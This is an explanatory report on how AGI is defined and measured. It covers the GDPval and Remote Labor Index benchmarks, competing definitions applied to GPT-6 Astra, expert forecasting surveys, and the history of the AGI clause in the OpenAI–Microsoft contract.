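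Even a machine that outperformed people at everything would not necessarily take every job. *Robo habilis* makes this argument using the law of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or 20 translations in an hour, and a person can write one of either. The machine gives up two translations for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to have people write reports. The law does not guarantee them a decent wage. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the article also quotes, says technologists expect machines that do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on.

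Employers can also adopt technology that is no better than people at a job. Automated telephone menus replaced many receptionists because they were cheaper, although they were no better at the work. The presence or absence of job losses is therefore poor evidence of whether a system meets the charter's definition. Profit is a third measure, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a figure of $100 billion.

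### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In September 2025, OpenAI launched GDPval, its own attempt to measure economically valuable work. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the company wanted to test "authentic work deliverables", such as legal briefs and engineering blueprints. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* links the test directly to the wording of OpenAI's mission.

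OpenAI's researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. From these sectors they chose 44 occupations, taking those with the highest total wages in each sector among the occupations whose work is mostly digital. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and included the files a worker would need. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's output with an expert's, without knowing which is which, and decide whether the model's is better, worse or about as good. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's output is rated better or about as good.

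In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied just under half of the comparisons and GPT-5 about 40 per cent. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* described the test as an attempt to justify the financial viability of OpenAI's models. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that designs its own test, although a competitor's model scored highest in the first results.

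Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which appeared a month after GDPval. It contains 240 freelance projects, including animated videos, 3D product models, architectural plans and small video games. Most came from people who had done the work for paying clients. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The main score is the percentage of projects that pass.

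Manus, the best agent in the first results, had a pass rate of 2.5 per cent. GPT-5 scored about 40 per cent on GDPval but less than 2 per cent on this test. These scores are all from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two tests than for judging current systems.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks largely involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit a language model. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to produce video, sound or three-dimensional designs and then check how they look or sound. The agents handed in corrupted files, videos much shorter than the client had ordered, and drawings of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

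The length of a project matters too, because errors accumulate. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent and it never catches them, and one bad step ruins the result, it will complete a three-step project 73 per cent of the time and a twenty-step project 12 per cent of the time. A worker who notices and fixes mistakes would do much better, so long projects partly test whether a model can do that.

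GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different grading standards. A GDPval grader picks the better of two pieces of work, so a model's flawed report can win if the expert's is also flawed. A Remote Labor Index evaluator judges whether a client would accept the work, so an animation missing its last scene fails, however good the rest is.

Neither test can establish that a system outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, and the tasks cover only part of what those workers do. A nursing task might involve writing up a case, for example, but not lifting a patient. OpenAI acknowledges that the coverage is limited. GDPval's headline score also counts ties, while the charter's definition requires a system to outperform people.

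The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance work, but it also records what clients paid. The best agents completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned less than $2,000 of a possible $143,991, or a little over 1 per cent of the money. Counting tasks and counting value therefore give different results in real data, as they do in the imaginary economy above.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes replacing fixed task lists with a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs several days of work at a computer. The judge might train the machine as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Developers don't know the job in advance, so they cannot prepare the machine for it specifically, and the machine has to learn, as Chollet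 wanted. But whether it passes would depend heavily on which job the judge chose.

### Whether pay is the right yardstick

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives OpenAI's definition as an example of a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. The paper's authors object that such definitions reduce complicated questions about what is worth building to economic metrics. A company has an obvious reason to want systems that can do paid work, but it doesn't follow that scientists or society should want the same thing.

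Pay is a poor guide to the worth of work because it also depends on how much money customers have and how scarce the workers are. A mathematician's proof may earn nothing for decades, while an employer may pay a great deal for a slightly more effective advertisement. If a definition of AGI weights tasks by wages, a system that wrote excellent advertisements could have a stronger claim to be AGI than one that proved important theorems.

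Unpaid work is the more awkward case because it often consists of the same tasks as paid work. A parent's work isn't counted even when a nanny would be paid to do the same things. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, equivalent to about two billion people working eight-hour days. The charter's wording can include this work, since it refers to "valuable" rather than paid work, and statisticians already estimate the value of housework from the cost of hiring someone to do it. The tests do not include it, because GDPval selects occupations by their wages and every project in the Remote Labor Index has a price.

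The best argument for basing a definition on paid work is that people outside AI laboratories have already chosen the tasks. When a client pays for a task, we know that at least one such person wanted it done, which we don't know about a grid puzzle or a card-sorting task. Governments also publish figures on employment and wages by occupation, so critics can check how much of the economy a test covers. They can't do the same for a test of "most cognitive tasks" because there is no census of those tasks.

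Paid work also matters directly to policy. Most households live on wages and many governments depend on taxing them, so a finance ministry has good reason to ask what share of wages goes to work that machines could do, even if it thinks pay is a poor measure of merit. That is a reason to use wages when forecasting the effects of AI, but it does not justify a laboratory ranking nursing, mathematics and advertising by wages when it decides what to build.

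## How verdicts and forecasts change with the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week two executives had said that AGI was here. Astra is a convenient case for comparing definitions because many results for it came out at once. It met one familiar standard for AGI, as had models from years before, but clearly fell short of another. For most of the other definitions, nobody had gathered the evidence needed to decide.

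### What the executives said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

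Brockman had discussed the subject with Thompson (2026) before the launch, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to a Chinese summary of the interview by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is a prediction about public opinion, and it does not specify which of the three models will cross the threshold. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, linked the claim to the definition in OpenAI's charter, but AGI Society found no definition in Brockman's own statement.

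Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter. Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that Huang declared AGI's arrival in a post on X, citing the rapid progress of AI and the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI had used to train Astra. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come. Chip counts measure the hardware used for a model, not what the model can do. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. Huang's commercial interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to test his claim.

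In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August, he was saying that the term was not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. A year later, OpenAI's president used the term to launch a product.

### One model under six definitions

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For some tests, it had no evidence about Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain, it listed only evidence from earlier GPT models.

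OpenAI's own figures for Astra were uneven. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, and none shows by itself whether a person would do better.

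Here is how Astra fares under six of the definitions explained in earlier sections:

| Definition | Requirement | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" | Equal to an unskilled person at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | General systems of about 2024 had already reached this level | Met |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most such tasks | No percentiles across a wide range of tasks | Evidence missing |
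| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100 per cent in every domain | In August, official scores covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Evidence missing, but a pass is unlikely |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No fixed threshold, though a system could aim to beat the median adult in all ten | No comparison with a representative sample of adults | Evidence missing |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Nearly perfect on unfamiliar games when it could keep its reasoning | Shown only for the games |
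| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Benchmarks and demonstrations of work at a computer | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | No evidence of physical work | Not met in full |

Astra is unlikely to pass on the ten domains because of long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information, and Musser reports that current models still do not learn as people do once training ends. If Astra loses even one point there, its total will be below 100, however well it does in mathematics.

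Researchers could fill some of these gaps with more testing. Giving the same tests to Astra and to enough adults would produce a profile of the model under Google DeepMind's framework. But to apply the charter's definition, an evaluator would have to decide before testing whether to count tasks or wages, and whether to include physical work. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and said that it could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. People are paid to do all three, but the charter's standard is *most* valuable work, and a demonstration does not show that Astra did the job better than a professional would have.

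Another difficulty is deciding which system to judge. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. AGI Society considers the result relevant to what OpenAI can build, but warns that Astra itself may not have all the abilities spread over several systems.

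### Ten tasks and a test from 1911

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The list began as a bet, made at the end of 2024, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, both would accept success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or a trained professional can do:

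- follow the plot of a new film and say what the characters want
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief that cites no imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that completed every task in the first group would still need to complete one of these three, so almost no human could pass. Astra's verification of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to one task and its results on the ARC games are relevant to another, which leaves it far short of the eight required.

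Demis Hassabis has proposed a more extreme test. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date is meant to separate invention from recall, because a model trained on modern textbooks can explain relativity without being able to discover it.

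Astra cannot take this test, because its training data is full of relativity. Somebody would have to train a model from scratch on old books and journals, which are far scarcer than web pages, and a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success would be evidence of genius in physics, but not of breadth. The test suits Hassabis's own definition, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the best scientists. Someone who thinks AGI means an ordinary person's range of abilities has no reason to require it.

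### Arguments that AGI came earlier, or has yet to come

Some people think the September claims came several years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist now at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because large language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now call the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slower and less reliable than its successors, but just as general in principle.

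A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this skill is special because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to everything else. Some people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, but he says language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

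His argument is strong if generality means only the range of tasks a model can do. It has little to do with level of performance, and he would not claim that the models of 2023 could do most jobs. He and a sceptic who requires at least the Competent level might therefore agree on all the facts.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whose disagreement is more substantial, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. By age thirteen, a child has heard about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than a hundred thousand times as many.

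A language model reads far more words than a child does, and whether this counts against calling it AGI depends on the purpose of the definition. An employer who wants a tax return does not care how much the model read, and neither OpenAI's charter nor the DeepMind grid takes it into account. It matters a great deal by Chollet's measure, because his formula divides by experience. But the formula also divides by prior knowledge, and the child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody knows how to express that inheritance as a number of words, so comparing word counts probably exaggerates the child's advantage.

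Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra in his own work, says that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that fits the first part of this description would come close to counting as AGI under several definitions. If a machine could do everything an experienced AI researcher does, and do it faster, Gubrud would have called it AGI in 1997, and it might well qualify under OpenAI's charter. Goertzel expected more of the term because he never regarded the human level as an important boundary.

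### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

Forecasts also depend on definitions, but the disagreement appears as a range of dates. The best-known example comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, included two questions that look almost equivalent.

The first concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave the first a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116.

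The forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to justify. An accountant's occupation consists of tasks such as checking invoices, preparing returns and calming clients. Fitting those tasks together is also a task. If machines can do every one of these tasks better and more cheaply, the accountant has nothing left to do. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

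*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its human authors revised, attributes the later date to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the instruction for both questions was "Think feasibility, not adoption," so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored it. They may have, since it is hard to think about surgeons without thinking of hospitals and licences. Different people also answered the two questions, and those in the occupations group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made full automation seem more remote.

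The form of a question can also change the answer. Some respondents to the survey gave the year by which an event would have a certain chance of happening, such as 50 per cent. Others were given a year and estimated the probability. The two methods should produce consistent forecasts, but people given fixed years tend to make later ones. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

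These forecasts are now old, and they were changing quickly when they were made. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164, so the first forecast moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. A forecast that moves by almost half a century in a year does not reflect a firm belief. The shift toward earlier dates is more reliable than either date, because forecasts made by other methods also moved earlier.

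The early date, 2047, is also not quite a forecast of AGI, because "every task" is a far stricter condition than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. People who quote it as the experts' date for AGI are swapping one definition for another. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as performing most economically valuable work "at or above human level", which is slightly easier to meet than the charter's "outperform".

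In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. For a smaller survey published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, most of them researchers, about the future of the field. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could hold this view and still expect a different approach to produce AGI by 2030.

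### The rules of Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy, gives each question rules for deciding when the event has happened. Two of its questions concern general AI, one about a "weakly general" system and the other about a "general" one.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, including images and sound |
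| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
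| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Both questions require a single unified system that can, for instance, talk about what it is doing in the game. A collection of narrow programs would fail this requirement, though it could pass Nilsson's test. The model car makes the second question much harder for a purely digital system. Even if Astra scored perfectly on everything else, the question would stay open until someone connected Astra or another system to a suitable robot.

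All four conditions for general AI have to hold, so the date depends on the slowest one. Suppose each had an 80 per cent chance of being within reach by a certain year. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. They are probably correlated, which raises the figure, but a forecast for the whole list still depends partly on the condition about robots and model cars.

The rules also require somebody to run the tests and announce the result. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, and no developer has much to gain from showing that a frontier model can play an Atari game from 1984. A forecasting question can therefore stay open after an AI system has the required ability. This drawback comes with rules that anyone can check, and it differs from the problem with "AGI era", which is too vague for any result to contradict.

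Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the predicted wait for thresholds like these had fallen from about 50 years to about five, including for thresholds that require robotics. They conclude that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

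### Legg's minimal and full AGI

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's two thresholds for AGI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

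He also proposed a way to tell when a system has reached AGI. It must first pass a broad set of tests covering typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for any ordinary task it cannot do. If they find none, the system qualifies. The search matters because any fixed set of tests will leave something out. Chollet would also judge AGI through a search, in his case for new puzzles. Legg's search has a time limit, although somebody would still have to decide how many months are enough and which failures are serious.

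On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Astra had been out for almost three months by then. If Legg had thought it could already do what most people do, he would have had no reason to leave a 35 per cent chance that minimal AGI would arrive in 2028 or later. His forecast therefore implies that he did not consider the models of the day to be minimal AGI, a less generous verdict than Brockman's or Huang's.

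Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2029. His definition is close to Legg's *full* AGI, which would follow in the early 2030s, by Legg's earlier estimate, if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Legg may have since revised his estimate of that interval, but if he hasn't, the two men disagree about how fast AI will progress, even though headlines giving 2028 for Legg and 2029 for Hassabis would suggest that they agree.

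## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a clause that would change Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The definition of AGI was therefore potentially worth billions of dollars to the two companies. They rewrote the clause several times, changing what counted as AGI, who decided whether OpenAI had reached it, and what Microsoft stood to lose.

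### The charter's words in a contract

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power, and thought that earning it by building a product would change its focus. Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted on limiting the license to pre-AGI technologies.

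The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, a collection of specialised programs that together did most paid work could meet the charter's definition but not the contract's. The contract keeps the charter's other ambiguities, such as whether to count tasks or wages, and lawyers might one day have to argue over them.

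The contract dealt with the ambiguity by specifying who would decide when AGI had been reached. Musk's 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, describes a licence that covers "pre-AGI" technology and leaves that decision to OpenAI's board. The board was hardly neutral, since it belonged to one of the parties. But a 2018 OpenAI term sheet, included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), states that its directors owed their duties only to the non-profit, not to investors. It also advises investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. A clause that cancels a partner's rights is less strange if both sides expect AGI to upset the whole economy.

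It is less clear how much Microsoft would have lost. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void". The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests a narrower loss, in which Microsoft would keep the models it already had but get no rights to the AGI system. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products. If it had lost all its rights, it would have had to withdraw those products or negotiate a new licence, whereas under the narrower reading it could have kept selling them until competitors with newer models took its customers.

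### A profit test

By early 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, but a vote by OpenAI's board could still cut off its access to AGI, the most valuable technology the investment might produce. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". GeekWire reports that he also called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

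Wired reported in June 2025 that the companies had added a second test in 2023, called "sufficient AGI", which depended on profit and required Microsoft's approval. The profit figure, about $100 billion, had come out in December 2024, when The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors, in a passage quoted by Willison. According to the documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

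The number is the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive under the limits on their returns, so for the purposes of the contract, AGI would arrive when OpenAI could pay them in full. This test measures profit rather than intelligence. A narrow system that designed extremely profitable drugs could pass it, while a general system might fail if several companies had equally good ones and price competition kept profits down.

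The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the $100 billion first. Someone would have had to judge a forecast of the system's earnings, so Microsoft's approval mattered a great deal.

The profit OpenAI needed to meet the definition of AGI may also have been rising. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the amount invested. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this as a goal in Microsoft's planning documents. According to GeekWire, a footnote added a 20 per cent annual increase starting in 2025, which would raise the figure to about $191 billion after four increases. It is not public whether the profit test rose at the same rate.

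It is also not publicly known how the profit test fitted with the older one, because the companies have not published the 2023 agreement. The Information's use of "only" implies that profit had become decisive, but Wired reported that the board could still declare AGI under the charter definition and that the profit test was an addition.

### Five levels and an unpublished paper

The contract may also have affected what OpenAI was willing to publish. In July 2024, its managers showed employees a five-level scale of progress, which The Decoder set out:

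| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions as well as answer |
| 4 | Innovators | Make new inventions |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an entire organisation |

The managers said that OpenAI was about to reach level 2, where a system solves problems as well as a person with a PhD working without tools. They did not label any level "AGI". The Decoder matched the charter's definition to level 5, but a level 3 agent that did most people's jobs under supervision might meet much of that definition. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on the scale, and whether there was a level 6.

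Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had held back a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", partly because of the Microsoft contract. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its best model at level 2 of 5, and its board had then declared AGI, Microsoft's lawyers would have quoted the paper to dispute the declaration. A more generous scale could have given outsiders grounds to say that OpenAI had reached AGI and was still licensing it to Microsoft. With no official scale, the board would have had more freedom to decide.

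OpenAI told Wired that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages of progress, not a scientific research paper. That could be true, and OpenAI may have had ordinary editorial reasons for not publishing the draft. The levels had already been in the press for almost a year, so the public missed only a detailed version endorsed by OpenAI. Still, Wired's report is the clearest evidence that a contractual definition of AGI affected how a laboratory communicated its research, though it is a single news report about one paper and does not show that OpenAI changed what it built.

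### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft as part of a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

Verification would also have cost Microsoft less than before. The agreement separated several rights that the older public descriptions had run together:

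| Right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and exclusive sale of access through Microsoft's Azure cloud | At AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| Licence to models and products, including those made after AGI | In 2032, regardless of AGI |

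The term in the last row was a large concession by OpenAI, since the purpose of the clause in 2019 had been to keep AGI out of the licence. OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's agreement, which put Microsoft in a strong bargaining position.

The terms for research methods mattered because they covered models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use, such as the unreleased system that later produced the Navier–Stokes proof. After verification, Microsoft could have kept using what OpenAI sold but lost access to what OpenAI was developing.

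The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them or what test the panel would apply. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their terms still stood. The statement included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", which Willison quotes, but did not repeat the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would use the charter's wording, the profit test or both, and the two could lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

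### Payments without AGI

Two months later, the companies abandoned the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage of revenue but with a limit on the total. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the limit is $38 billion. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

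The announcement does not contain the term AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* reported that the companies had officially dropped it. Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports this. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), published in July, describes the partnership as revised "again", but the loss of exclusivity it reports was already in the April terms.

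### Four imaginary declarations

The effect of the changes is easiest to see by supposing that OpenAI had declared AGI on four different dates.

| Declaration | Who would have decided | What Microsoft would have lost | Not public or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI system, and possibly to older models | How far the loss extended |
| 2024 | The board under the charter test, or OpenAI with Microsoft's approval under the profit test | Much the same as in 2022 if the board's decision stood, and nothing if Microsoft could refuse | The 2023 agreement, and which test prevailed |
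| December 2025 | The expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration | Its revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods | The panel's members and its test |
| September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing under the published terms | Whether any special term for research methods survives |

If OpenAI's board had declared in 2022 that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft's best protection would have been that nobody would have believed it. ChatGPT was released only in November of that year and made frequent elementary mistakes. But if the board had the power that Musk's complaint describes, Microsoft would still have had to go to court and argue about what "most economically valuable work" means.

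Declaring AGI in 2024 would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own scale, on which its managers had not yet claimed level 2. The declaration would probably also have failed the profit test, because OpenAI was losing money and would have had to persuade Microsoft that its existing models could earn about $100 billion.

In December 2025, OpenAI could have gone to the panel with GPT-5.2's strong results on GDPval. A panel that read the charter's words "outperforms" and "most" strictly would have rejected them, because GDPval counts ties as well as wins and covers only a minority of paid work. A more lenient panel might have accepted them, ending payments worth billions of dollars.

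As far as the published terms show, by September 2026 it made no financial difference to either company whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft would have kept collecting payments until 2030 or until they reached the limit, and kept using OpenAI's models until 2032, whatever Brockman said about GPT-6 Astra.

### Who wanted AGI early, and who wanted it late

Under every version of the contract before April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI came early. AGI would have let it keep its most advanced technology to itself under the 2019 terms, or stop sharing revenue under the 2025 terms. For the same reasons, Microsoft was better off if AGI came late or never.

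These incentives had limits. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI had declared AGI and Microsoft had thought the declaration false, OpenAI would have faced its main supplier in court. Other investors might also have worried that OpenAI would reinterpret their rights. OpenAI probably benefited more from bargaining with the power to declare AGI than it would have from using it.

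Microsoft also had less reason to want a declaration of AGI delayed once it owned about 27 per cent of the restructured OpenAI. For every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay Microsoft, roughly 27 cents would have come back to Microsoft through the value of its shares, ignoring tax. The October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. It even had a small reason to welcome a declaration, because until OpenAI made one, the terms limited the computing power of any models Microsoft built for that purpose with OpenAI's technology.

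Musk wanted OpenAI's technology to count as AGI already. His 2024 complaint suggested that Q*, a reported OpenAI project, might be "an even clearer and more striking example of AGI", which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. In 2023 he had told his advisers that he worried about Microsoft gaining "de facto control over AGI". The clause gave Musk, who ran a competing AI company from 2023, a reason to argue for a broad definition of AGI. The courts never had to choose a definition, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

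Fixed dates removed the risk that a finding of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years. If nothing could stop the payments, they would total $50 billion. If there were a one-in-five chance each year that a panel would verify AGI before the payment fell due, Microsoft could expect only 10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵), or about $27 billion. It could therefore accept a limit well below $50 billion and still be better off. Microsoft was also becoming less dependent on OpenAI. By June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) was describing its effort to build competing models.

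OpenAI gave up the chance of ending the payments early, but it gained a limit on their total and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. A possible stock market listing also gave it a reason to want predictable obligations. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* describes plans for a listing that could value the company at up to $1 trillion, and a document in which OpenAI told investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. OpenAI called this a standard warning unrelated to a listing. But anyone valuing the company would find a capped payment with an end date much easier to assess than one that depended on what unnamed experts thought about AGI. The companies said the new terms offered "greater predictability", which is consistent with this, though neither has said that the listing was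 the motive.

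## How definitions affect investment and the choice of research projects

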